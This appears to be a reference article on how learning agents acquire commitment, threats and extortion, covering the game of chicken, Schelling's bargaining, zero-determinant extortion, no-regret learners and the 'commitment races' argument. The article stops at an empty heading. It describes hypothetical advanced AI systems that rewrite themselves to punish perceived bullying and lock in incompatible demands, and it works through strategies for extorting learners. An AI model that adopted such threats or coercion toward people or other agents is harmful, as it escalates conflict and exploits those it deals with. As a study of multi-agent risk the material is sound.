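# Learned commitment and threat behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning

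## Commitment, threats and learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and reward. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Over many repetitions, training shifts its behavior toward the actions that earned more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. When their interests partly conflict, an agent that never adjusts its behavior may end up with the larger share if the others adjust to it. Economists studied this advantage among people, under the name of commitment, long before anyone trained agents against each other. It is less clear whether agents learn commitment unprompted during training, and what happens when two agents have both learned it.

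### How agents learn in each other's company

An agent's policy is its rule for acting. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a rule that gives each available action a probability, based on everything the agent has observed, done and received so far. Adjustable numbers called parameters (in a neural network, the weights) determine those probabilities. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a hundred rounds of a game.

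Policy-gradient methods change the parameters in small steps. The agent plays some episodes, the training program estimates which small change would have raised the expected reward, and it moves the parameters a little in that direction. Write θ for the agent's parameters, φ for its opponent's, and V(θ, φ) for the agent's expected reward. One update is then

θ ← θ + δ · ∂V(θ, φ)/∂θ

where δ, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The formula holds φ fixed. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, calls this the "naive" gradient because it ignores the fact that the opponent is learning too. An agent that follows it is a naive learner: it improves its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Standard single-agent algorithms make the same assumption, as Weis and colleagues point out, and in company the assumption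 is false. Every update by one agent changes the problem that the other is solving.

### The game of chicken

Two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants to hold course while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. All the examples that follow use the version below, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
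| A goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of everyone's behavior in which each player does as well as it can, given what the others are predicted to do. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes. If driver B swerves, driver A gets 4 by going straight and 3 by swerving. If B goes straight, A gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. So in one equilibrium A goes straight and B swerves, and in the other they do the reverse. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain a point by going straight instead.

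There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let q be the probability that B swerves. Swerving earns A an average of 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, and going straight earns 4q. These are equal when q = 1/2, and by symmetry A also swerves with probability 1/2. Each driver then expects 2 points, and they crash a quarter of the time.

The payoffs alone don't determine which of these three equilibria is played. Myerson analyses a similar game in which two people each either claim a valuable asset or defer. He interprets the asymmetric equilibria as ownership, since everybody expects one particular person to claim and the other therefore defers. He interprets the mixed equilibrium as ill-defined property rights. If the asset is worth 99 and each side loses 1 in a fight, then in the mixed equilibrium each side claims with probability 0.99 and has an expected gain of zero. Custom or history can settle who claims,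 and so can one side having already fixed its move. In chicken, if B knows for certain that A is going straight, B gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so B swerves and A gets 4.

Naive learners reach the same outcome without reasoning about each other. Let p be A's probability of swerving and q be B's. A's expected reward is p + 4q − 2pq, so its gradient is 1 − 2q, and B's is 1 − 2p. Each learner moves toward swerving when the other swerves less than half the time, and toward going straight when the other swerves more than half the time. Suppose A starts at 0.45 and B at 0.55, with a learning rate of 0.1. After one update the probabilities are 0.44 and 0.56. The gap grows by a fifth at every step, and after thirteen steps A always goes straight and B always swerves. A then gets 4 and B gets 1 because of a small chance difference in their starting probabilities.

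If A is fixed at p = 0 rather than reaching it by chance, B's gradient is 1 at every step, whatever B does. If B starts with a 50% chance of swerving, it will always swerve after five updates. A then gets the best payoff in the table without learning anything.

Most experiments in this field repeat the game, so moves can depend on earlier rounds. The simplest policies for a repeated game are memory-one policies, which depend only on the last joint move. Such a policy is described by five probabilities, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In chicken, a driver whose five probabilities of swerving are all zero is unconditionally committed to going straight. A driver that swerves first and then copies the other's last move has a conditional policy. Against this copier, swerving every round earns 3 a round, alternating between the two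 moves averages 2.5, and going straight every round earns 4 once and then nothing. The opponent therefore does best to swerve in every round except the last of an episode, when the copier can no longer respond, and both get 3 in each of those earlier rounds. But if two copiers ever crash, they crash in every remaining round, because each copies the other's last move.

### Binding oneself, and threatening

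Commitment means fixing one's future behavior, or the rule that governs it, so that others must adapt to it. The economist Thomas Schelling gives the classic treatment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), which rests on the paradox that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 is useless if the seller knows the true figure, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

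According to Schelling, the bet works only if the seller sees and understands it; otherwise the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The third party must also stay out of reach, because a seller who can find that person can offer a small sum for the buyer's release. Timing matters too. Schelling imagines a culture in which a certain oath makes any offer final, so whoever swears first wins. But if the parties bargain by post, both may swear to incompatible prices before either receives the other's letter. The sale then fails, even though a range of prices would have suited them both.

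A threat is a policy of harming another agent if it does not comply, even though carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. A shopkeeper who says he will match a rival's price cut may only be warning the rival of what he would want to do anyway. In Schelling's analysis, someone who threatens to ram a car that does not yield has no incentive to do it, either before the event or after. He makes the threat to get the other driver to yield, and if it works he never has to carry it out. To be credible, he must convince the other driver that he would go through with an act that he would by then prefer to avoid. People do this by staking their reputation, signing contracts, handing the decision to an agent with different incentives, or, like Schelling's driver, speeding up until they can no longer stop.

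A trained policy with fixed parameters can address that problem because it does not reconsider at the critical moment. If the parameters are still changing, however, updates can erode the policy's credibility, as a small bargaining game in Hutter shows. A proposer divides $10, either 5 and 5 or 8 for itself and 2 for the responder, and the responder may reject the unfair split and leave both with nothing. The proposer earns more on average by being fair as long as the responder accepts unfair offers less than five-eighths of the time. But the responder's naive gradient is proportional to 2(1 − f), where f is the probability of a fair offer, so it is positive whenever unfair offers occur. Each unfair offer trains the responder to prefer $2 to nothing, so its readiness to reject lasts only while such offers are very rare.

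Game theorists model successful commitment as a sequence of moves. The Stackelberg leader fixes a strategy first, and the follower sees it and plays a best response. The leader chooses the strategy that gives it the highest payoff after the follower responds. In chicken, if the leader commits to swerving with a probability p below one half, the follower always swerves and the leader earns 4 − p. If p is above one half, the follower goes straight and the leader earns only p. The leader's best choice is p = 0, which earns it 4, twice its payoff in the mixed equilibrium. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir showed that a leader that can commit to a randomized strategy gets at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game (an equilibrium in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither wants to disobey). *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*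 gives a short proof of this result.

The Stackelberg model assigns the roles of leader and follower in advance, so it does not explain which player gets to lead. The roles matter in chicken, where the leader receives a payoff of 4 and the follower receives 1.

### The commitment races problem

In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before the other, but both lose if they commit to incompatible demands. The name comes from *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on the safety of advanced AI. The post is an informal argument with no theorem or experiment, and it is labeled "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held".

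Kokotajlo's argument concerns consequentialists in a narrow sense, meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such an agent a bully because it will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and a coward because it conforms to whatever incentives others have set up, even maliciously, unless it fears for its reputation. When two such agents interact, the one that commits first controls much of what the other does, as in the game of chicken, where the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins.

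An agent commits "first" here if the other agent knows of the commitment when making its own choice. The order depends on each agent's subjective timeline of learning about the other, not on clock time. Two agents therefore commit "at the same time" if neither yet knows of the other's commitment, as with Schelling's crossing letters. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two advanced AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (both are textbook formulas for a fair division, but they can disagree). When they meet years later, each concludes that the other is bullying it.

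Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents who see this coming have a reason to commit before they have finished thinking. They would all benefit from first learning more about the world and each other, but each can gain an advantage by moving early, so they commit sooner than is wise. In response to the objection that brutal threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people, he argues that software can rewrite itself in ways that a person cannot, that its promises may be easier to verify, and that it may be less restrained by the damage to reputation that deters human bullies. He also notes that people do get into such fights, especially under anarchy. These replies make the danger plausible but don't show how likely it is, and he acknowledges that he is not certain the problem is a big one.

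An agent can remove the incentive to commit against it by sometimes refusing to yield, but this lowers its own payoff. Suppose that two drivers would otherwise both swerve, for 3 each, and that B responds to a known commitment to go straight by swerving only 70 percent of the time. The committed driver then averages 2.8 and would have done better to swerve. B averages 0.7, when always swerving would have brought 1. A best responder would always swerve, so B's policy of sometimes refusing is itself a commitment, and two agents with such policies but different ideas of a fair demand face the same problem as in Kokotajlo's example. Nobody seems to have a settled answer. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, first argued that an agent can easily resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it has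 committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, still listed the danger in its April 2026 research agenda, writing that credible commitments could open new routes to cooperation but could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

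Kokotajlo's agents deliberate about commitments and then adopt them. Naive learners do not deliberate, but half of his description fits them well, because they conform to the incentives that the other agent's behavior creates, regardless of how those incentives arose. This is why B gave way in five updates above. Whether training also produces the bully is an empirical question.

### Committed in the policy, or in the learning rule

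A learning agent can be unyielding in its policy, which determines how it responds to moves within an episode. It can also be unyielding in its learning rule, which updates the policy from experience and determines how the agent responds to the other agent's learning.

An agent can respond to its opponent's moves within an episode without changing its policy across episodes, and the reverse is also possible. An agent with frozen parameters that copies its opponent's last move reacts to every move, but its policy never changes. In Chicken, a naive learner may go straight in every round of one episode and still drift toward swerving over the next thousand episodes, because the crashes enter its gradient. Someone watching only one episode would call the naive learner the stubborn one, even though a patient opponent can change its policy and can't change the copying agent's.

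Commitment in the learning rule can be as simple as a learning rate of zero. A more elaborate example is learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), a rule that computes each step by accounting for how the opponent will learn from it. Hutter treats the choice of algorithm, together with the size of the learning step it assumes for the opponent, as a strategic move by the principal, whoever deploys the agent. On this view, two principals play their own game by choosing learning rules before their agents start to play.

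A slower learner does not always win. In chicken, for example, two naive learners with learning rates of 0.2 and 0.05 might both start by swerving with probability 0.3. Both drift toward swerving at first. The fast learner's probability passes 0.5 on its third update, when the slow learner's has reached only 0.34. The slow learner then reverses and ends up going straight, which earns it 4 points. If both start at 0.7, they drift toward going straight, the fast learner gets there first, and the slow one has to swerve. Being early and being unresponsive are separate advantages, and the starting probabilities determine which one matters.

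In some recent systems, a fixed policy can adapt to its opponent within an episode, so freezing an agent's weights does not prove that it is committed. Weis and colleagues trained sequence models, which take in the entire history of an episode, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, defecting gives a player a higher payoff, but mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection. In one experiment, the researchers trained an agent only against randomly drawn memory-one opponents, and it learned to identify its opponent within an episode and settle on a best response. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned extortion, a way of playing in which the opponent's gains always come with larger gains for the extortioner. The frozen agent gave in because its fixed policy still adapted to its opponent's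 play. Checking whether such an agent is committed therefore requires testing how it responds to pressure after its weights are frozen.

### A test for commitment races in training

The experiments in this field differ in their games, algorithms and measures, and few of their authors set out to look for commitment races. A common yardstick therefore helps. The one below is this reference's own working test; it is not an established definition, and neither Schelling nor Kokotajlo states it. Training produces a commitment race if

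- (a) an agent gains by being unresponsive to an opponent that adapts;
- (b) training finds this behavior and rewards it;
- (c) two such agents do worse together than two ordinary learners would;
- (d) there is an advantage in being earlier or less responsive than the other.

Chicken's payoffs are enough to satisfy (a), as the example of the driver held at p = 0 showed. Condition (b) is harder to meet. In that example, a person fixed p at 0. Hard-coding a stubborn agent shows that commitment would benefit the agent, but not that an agent would learn to commit.

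Condition (c) needs a baseline, which varies with the game. In chicken, two naive learners normally end up with payoffs of 4 and 1, an average of 2.5 each, so a pair of unyielding agents that crash in most rounds falls far below the baseline. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners tend to end in mutual defection, so the baseline is low. Mutual pressure can even help there. Weis and colleagues report that two agents trained to extort moved each other toward cooperation. Such a result can satisfy (a) and (b) without being a race in the harmful sense.

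Condition (d) separates a race from an ordinary bad outcome. Two agents may both learn to be stubborn and both lose reward as a result, even if neither could have gained by becoming stubborn first. To show a race, an experiment has to vary the timing or responsiveness of one agent, for instance by giving it a head start or a different learning rate, and find that the change moves reward from one agent to the other.

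## Theory of playing against a learner

In chicken, a player who never swerves earns 4 points a round against a naive learner. Chicken is an easy case for a committed player, but computer scientists, physicists and biologists have also worked out how much such a player earns in other games and against other kinds of learner. In nearly all of this work, the researchers choose the committed strategy themselves, so the results show how much commitment earns, but not whether a learner would discover it through training.

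### Leading a Q-learner

When the US government auctions radio licenses, the law forbids bidders to negotiate with each other, but they can still threaten each other through their bids. Stone and Littman give an example in *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*. Bidder A is about to win license 37 for $1 million, while A and B compete for license 63. B then bids $1.1 million for license 37 and, at the same time, $13,000,037 for license 63. The last two digits of the second bid match the number of license 37.

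Littman and Stone (2001) studied such wordless threats in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* by having fixed strategies play simple repeated games against Q-learners. A Q-learner estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. It corrects its estimates after every round and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. One learner, Q0, had no memory, and the other, Q1, remembered its own last move. Both chose at random in a tenth of the rounds. Littman and Stone ran each pairing 100 times for 30,000 rounds and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds.

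Bully and Godfather are two strategies for leading an opponent that learns. Bully works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then always plays the action that gives Bully the highest payoff after that reply. It is a Stackelberg leader that doesn't randomize. Godfather picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels (the most each can guarantee itself whatever the other does). It plays its half of the pair as long as the opponent played the other half in the previous round. Otherwise, it plays whatever holds the opponent down to its security level. In the prisoner's dilemma, this amounts to copying the opponent's last move. In chicken, Godfather punishes by going straight even when it loses points too, so it is making a threat in the full sense.

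The table gives the average points per round that each strategy earned against Q1. In all three games, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1. In chicken, "defecting" means going straight. In the assurance game, matching the other player's move matters more than cooperating.

| Game | A second Q1 | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
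| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Chicken | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

In this version of chicken, a driver who goes straight gets 3.5 if the other driver swerves and 1 if both go straight. Bully always goes straight, and the learner swerves except in the 5 percent of rounds when a random move sends it straight too. Bully's expected payoff is therefore 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1, or 3.375, almost exactly what it earned.

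Bully gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to any fixed action there is to defect. A leader has to make its cooperation conditional, as Godfather does. Q1 discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round. With payoffs of 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, Q1 learns to cooperate with Godfather because steady cooperation has a discounted value of 30, compared with about 26 for alternating between the two moves and 14 for steady defection.

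Godfather's threat mostly fails against the memoryless Q0, which can't connect a bad round with its own defection a round earlier. Godfather averages only 1.38 against it. Littman and Stone conclude that an agent may benefit from convincing a leader that it is too limited to be worth threatening. For chicken, Stone and Littman advise, "Feign stupidity!" Two clever opponents would play a game of chicken over learning itself, each holding off for as long as possible in the hope that the other learns first.

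They did not publish results for leaders playing each other, but two Bullies would crash in every round and get 1 point each. Two Q1 learners do far better, with 2.87. They swerve most of the time, try going straight every few dozen rounds, score worse once the other readjusts, and return to swerving.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Godfather settles for an equal split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found fixed strategies that secure an unequal one. Suppose that the lone defector gets 5, mutual cooperators 3 each, mutual defectors 1 each, and the lone cooperator 0. The extortioner X wants her gain over the mutual-defection payoff to be three times that of her opponent Y, whatever Y does:

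s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)

where s_X and s_Y are the players' long-run average scores. The multiple, here 3, is the extortion factor.

X uses a memory-one strategy. Write CC, CD, DC and DD for the outcomes of a round, with X's move first, and p₁ to p₄ for X's probabilities of cooperating after each. Let v₁ to v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds that end in each outcome. Press and Dyson obtain their result from a determinant, but simple counting also gives it. X cooperates in the CC and CD rounds, so she cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Each of her moves also follows from the previous outcome, so the same share equals p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

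(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

This equation holds for every strategy of Y, and X alone controls its coefficients, so she can choose them to enforce the relation she wants.

Measured from the mutual-defection payoff of 1, X's payoffs in the four outcomes are 2, −1, 4 and 0, and Y's are 2, 4, −1 and 0. X's minus three times Y's gives −4, −13, 7 and 0. If X makes her coefficients proportional to these numbers, with a scale φ, her strategy is

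p = (1 − 4φ, 1 − 13φ, 7φ, 0).

All four are valid probabilities as long as 0 < φ ≤ 1/13. At the midpoint, φ = 1/26, the strategy is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. X switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back again with probability 7/26, so in the long run 7/11 of the rounds are CC and 4/11 are DC. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, about 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, about 1.91. X's gain over mutual defection is about 2.73, three times Y's gain of about 0.91.

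Y would like to punish X for this, but every way of doing so lowers his own score. Y's gain is always a quarter of what the two players together earn above mutual defection. That joint gain is 4 points in a CC round, 3 when one player defects, and 0 when both do. Y can raise his own score only by raising the pair's total, and three quarters of any increase goes to X.

Suppose Y defects once and otherwise always cooperates. If X is cooperating in that round, Y gains 2 points at once by defecting, but X's probability of cooperating in the next round falls from 11/13 to 1/2. Each time X cooperates instead of defecting is worth about 7.1 points to Y, including the effect on later rounds, so Y loses about 2.5 points later. If X is defecting in that round, Y gains 1 point by defecting too and loses about 1.9 later. Constant defection is worse still, because X never cooperates after both players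 defect, so both stay at 1 point a round.

Y can give in without understanding any of this. Suppose he is a naive learner who always defects, then very rarely begins to cooperate after a DD round. Each attempt loses him 1 point. With probability 7/26, X responds by cooperating for two rounds on average, during which Y defects and gets 5 points per round instead of 1. His expected return is about 2.15 points, so the gradient points toward more cooperation. In ten simulations by Press and Dyson with an extortion factor of 5, Y took small steps that raised his score, and every run ended at the extortioner's maximum of 3.94, with 1.59 for Y.

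They conjectured that such a path to the maximum always exists. *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Chen and Zinger, 2014) proved the stronger result that every path along which Y steadily improves leads to the maximum. The proof requires that the players' combined payoff when only one defects is higher than under mutual defection and lower than under mutual cooperation. It also requires that Y keeps improving while he can, without slowing toward a standstill. The result applies to smooth improvement, which real training only approximates because its estimates are noisy and its steps are finite.

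Extortion has limits even in theory. As the extortion factor grows, X's best score approaches 13/3 and Y's falls toward 1, where he has no reason left to cooperate. Press and Dyson also distinguish a Y who only adjusts his play to raise his own score from a Y who realizes that X could change her strategy. For the second Y, the game becomes an ultimatum. He can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, until X lowers her factor. If X has fixed her strategy and will not revise it, refusing gets him nothing. *Outlearning extortioners* examines "unbending" players, against whom the extortioner may be the one who has to adapt. Chen and Zinger point out that studies of whole populations, in which extortioners also meet each other, found extortion unstable. Two extortioners who reach mutual defection never leave it. All of this assumes that one side adapts and the other stays fixed, as when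 Weis and colleagues trained an extortioner against a frozen agent.

The same counting argument shows that X can also fix Y's score. If she plays (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), Y averages exactly 2 points whatever he does, so a naive learner's gradient is zero. Press and Dyson observe that X could reward any habit of Y's that she likes, and so guide his development, by switching among strategies that fix different scores. This is an early description of opponent shaping, which means choosing one's behavior or updates to steer what another agent learns. Press and Dyson advise X to switch slowly, because she has to observe Y over many rounds to see how he is responding, and he is changing in the meantime.

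### What no-regret learners give away

Press and Dyson's victim learns by gradient ascent. Computer scientists also describe learners more broadly, by how well they do rather than how they compute their moves. A learner's regret after T rounds is the reward that the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus the reward the learner earned. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

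*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) showed that under mild conditions a player can always secure at least the Stackelberg payoff against a no-regret learner. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) notes that a leader can achieve this by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round, with a total shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the leader's strategy never changes, the same reply is best in every round, and the learner adds to its regret each time it plays something worse. It can therefore do so only in a vanishing share of the rounds. The leader needs to know nothing about how the learner works beyond its no-regret property.

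If the learner has only two actions, the leader can't get more than the Stackelberg payoff either. In chicken, a committed driver can therefore count on 4 points a round, and no strategy can get more than that from a no-regret learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the limit is 1 point a round. Cooperating always earns at least 1 point less than defecting would have earned against the same move, so a learner that keeps cooperating accumulates regret. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in almost every round, and neither Godfather nor the extortioner can get it to keep cooperating.

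This is consistent with adaptive victims cooperating with an extortioner, because those victims learn differently. Press and Dyson's victim adjusts a policy for the repeated game and measures the long-run score, which includes the effects of the extortioner's reactions. Regret as defined here compares single actions as if the opponent's later moves would have stayed the same. A learner that ignores these reactions can't be swayed by a conditional threat or benefit from a conditional promise.

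With three or more actions, some no-regret learners let the leader earn more than the Stackelberg payoff. Deng and colleagues proved this for mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose record so far is clearly worse than another's. A small made-up game shows how. The leader chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
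| Up | 0, 0.1 | 0, −1 | −4, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. But if the leader plays Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle. If the leader plays Down half the time or less, it earns nothing on average when the learner plays Right. No fixed strategy earns the leader more than 0.

Now suppose that the game lasts 1,000 rounds and that the learner always plays the column with the highest total so far. The leader plays Up for the first 500 rounds, and the learner plays Left. By then Left's total is 50, Middle's is −500, and Right's is 0. The leader then plays Down for the remaining 500 rounds. After 50 of them, Left's total has fallen to zero and the learner switches to Right. Middle is now the best reply to Down, but its total is still −450 and doesn't reach zero until the last round. The leader therefore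 gets 4 points per round for about 450 rounds, which brings its average over the whole game to 1.8 points per round.

The learner ends with a total of about 0, and no single column played throughout would have earned more, so it has no regret. But if it had played Middle in every round where it played Right, it would have earned about 450 more. Swap regret measures how much a learner could have gained by replacing one action with another wherever it used it. Deng and colleagues proved that a leader can't get more than the Stackelberg payoff from a learner whose swap regret also grows more slowly than T.

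Holding firm against a learner is thus safe, though not always the most profitable strategy. In the made-up game, the leader earns its extra profit by changing its behavior at the right moment. It still does not respond to the learner's moves, because it could have written down all 1,000 of its own in advance.

Several learners can be harder to lead than one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which a leader facing two no-regret learners earns strictly less than its Stackelberg payoff, where that payoff is calculated as if the learners reply with a Nash equilibrium between themselves. No-regret learners may instead settle into correlated play, so the leader can count only on what it would get if they replied with a correlated equilibrium.

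A leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs also has to find out which strategy to commit to. It can try strategies and watch how the learner replies, but the learner needs time to settle after each change. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that a search needing Q queries to a perfect best responder may take a number of rounds exponential in Q against an arbitrary no-regret learner. The paper also describes a game with M actions in which a leader can find its Stackelberg strategy in a number of rounds polynomial in M against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many against mean-based learners, even though these are the learners a leader can gain the most from once it knows their payoffs.

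*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) addresses the same problem of leading a learner whose payoffs are unknown. It measures a leader's performance by Stackelberg regret, the amount by which the leader's earnings fall short of the Stackelberg payoff. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) compares three increasingly strong definitions of swap regret for games in which a strategy is more complicated than a choice from a list. A claim that a learner is safe from exploitation in such a game needs to specify which definition the learner satisfies.

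### Choosing what one's own agent learns

So far one player has led and the other has learned, but someone must choose these roles. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* calls the principals' choice of learning rules a learning game, and defines a learning equilibrium as a pair of algorithms such that neither principal gains by switching. Two learners that reliably converge to a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game are not necessarily in a learning equilibrium, since one principal might do better by deploying a different algorithm.

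Suppose that in the learning game for chicken, each principal deploys either a naive learner or an agent that always goes straight. If both deploy naive learners, one learner ends up with a payoff of 4 and the other with 1. Chance determines which gets 4, so each principal's expected payoff is 2.5.

| | B deploys a learner | B deploys a committed agent |
|---|---|---|
| A deploys a learner | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 4 |
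| A deploys a committed agent | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is again a game of chicken, in which deploying a learner corresponds to swerving. If the principals choose simultaneously and neither has reason to expect the other to back down, then in the symmetric equilibrium each deploys a committed agent with probability 0.6. They crash 36 percent of the time and expect 1.6 points each, well below the 2.5 each would expect if both deployed learners. Littman and Stone's remark about holding off learning applies quite literally here. Brown and colleagues study the same choice more generally and ask when two learners with no swap regret are stable, meaning that neither player would gain by becoming a leader.

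A principal can also gain an advantage by lying to an ordinary learning algorithm. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that users who tell a learning agent what they want and then let it play for them can gain by misreporting their goals. In chicken, a user might tell the agent that a crash is worth 2 points instead of its true value of 0. Going straight then has the higher reported payoff whatever the other driver does, so the agent learns to always go straight. An honest user's agent learns to swerve in response, and the misreporting user gets 4 points. If both users lie this way, their agents crash in every round, which is a reasonably good result according to the false payoffs they were given.

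This is a version of Schelling's advice to hand a decision to someone with different incentives. It also means an agent can keep learning with an ordinary learning rule and still refuse to yield, because yielding gains it nothing under its reward function.

Kolumbus and Nisan found that such incentives can overturn familiar results about honesty. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidding one's true value leaves no profit. When regret-minimizing agents bid for them, users instead prefer to report their true values to their agents in the first-price auction and gain by misreporting them in the second-price auction.

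### Learning speed as commitment

An agent that learns slowly resembles a committed one, at least for a while. Biologists reached this idea by asking how two species that benefit each other divide the benefit. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argued that the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share, contrary to the standard expectation, the Red Queen hypothesis, that the faster-evolving species wins. They wrote that slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species", so that it can commit to threats.

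In their model, being slower is an advantage only for some payoffs. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) restates the model with a game whose payoffs depend on a number k. The game has two stable arrangements, each paying 2 to one population and 1 to the other, so each population prefers a different one. If both populations insist on their preferred arrangement, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets k. When k is above 1, more starting points lead to the arrangement the slower population prefers, and when k is below 1, more lead to the one the faster population prefers.

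The chicken matrix used here has the same payoff differences as the borderline case, k = 1, so neither speed has an overall advantage and the outcome depends on where the learners start. If the two naive learners from the earlier example, with learning rates of 0.2 and 0.05, both start with a 0.6 probability of swerving, the fast one's probability falls below one half first. After 18 updates it always goes straight and gets 4, while the slow one always swerves and gets 1. If both start at 0.4, each learner moves in the opposite direction, and the slow one ends up getting 4.

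Both cases follow from an exact rule. Let x be the fast learner's distance above one half, y the slow learner's, and a and b their respective learning rates. When the steps are small, bx² − ay² stays constant until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. If it is negative, y cannot change sign, so the slow learner stays on its side of one half and the fast one has to accommodate it. With rates of 0.2 and 0.05, the fast learner has to accommodate unless it starts more than twice as far from one half as the slow one.

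A low learning rate therefore preserves a learner's initial inclination, which helps a learner that leans toward going straight and hurts one that leans toward swerving. In the extreme case, a learner with a learning rate of zero that starts with a 0.6 probability of swerving keeps that probability. Its opponent learns to go straight, so the learner averages 0.6 points, less than the 1 point it would get by always swerving. A Stackelberg leader does well because it chooses the policy that it then keeps, whereas a low learning rate does not help a learner choose a good policy.

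The payoffs determine which kind of start is more common. If each driver lost 2 points in a crash instead of getting 0, each learner would drift toward swerving whenever the other's probability of swerving was below three quarters. Both learners would then drift toward swerving in nine sixteenths of all pairs of starting probabilities, and the slower one tends to win from those starts. Both would drift toward going straight in only one sixteenth. More dangerous crashes therefore favor the slower learner, which fits the model's result for k above 1.

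In a later model, Gao, Li and Wang (2015, *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*) found that adding rewards, or making the two species' payoffs or numbers of partners unequal, can move the advantage from the slower species to the faster one and back. Veller and colleagues modeled finite populations in which rare mutations occasionally move the two species from one stable arrangement to the other. Over long periods the starting point stops mattering, and many of the short-run results disappear or reverse. The effect of generation time, for example, disappears. Comparing fast and slow learners in a single training run measures only short-run effects.

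The slow side does behave like a true Stackelberg leader when each of its members faces its own population of much faster adapters. *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions* (Damore and Gore, 2011) models hosts that each carry their own population of symbionts, such as gut bacteria. If the symbionts evolve much faster than the hosts, the outcome is the same as if the host moved first. In chicken, a host that goes straight soon carries symbionts that swerve, so it gets 4. A host that swerves soon carries symbionts that go straight, so it gets 1. Natural selection therefore favors going straight, even if most hosts begin by swerving.

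The slow learner in the earlier example never makes this comparison, because its gradient reflects only its opponent's current policy. It doesn't observe how the opponent would have adapted to a different policy. To find the leader's strategy, a learning process has to try several policies and score each one after the opponent has adapted to it.

Moving first is an advantage only when both sides can gain by coordinating. Damore and Gore found that it handicaps the host in antagonistic relationships, such as those with parasites. The parasite gains at the host's expense, and a host that changes slowly is easier to exploit.

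## Theory of opponent shaping: LOLA and its corrections

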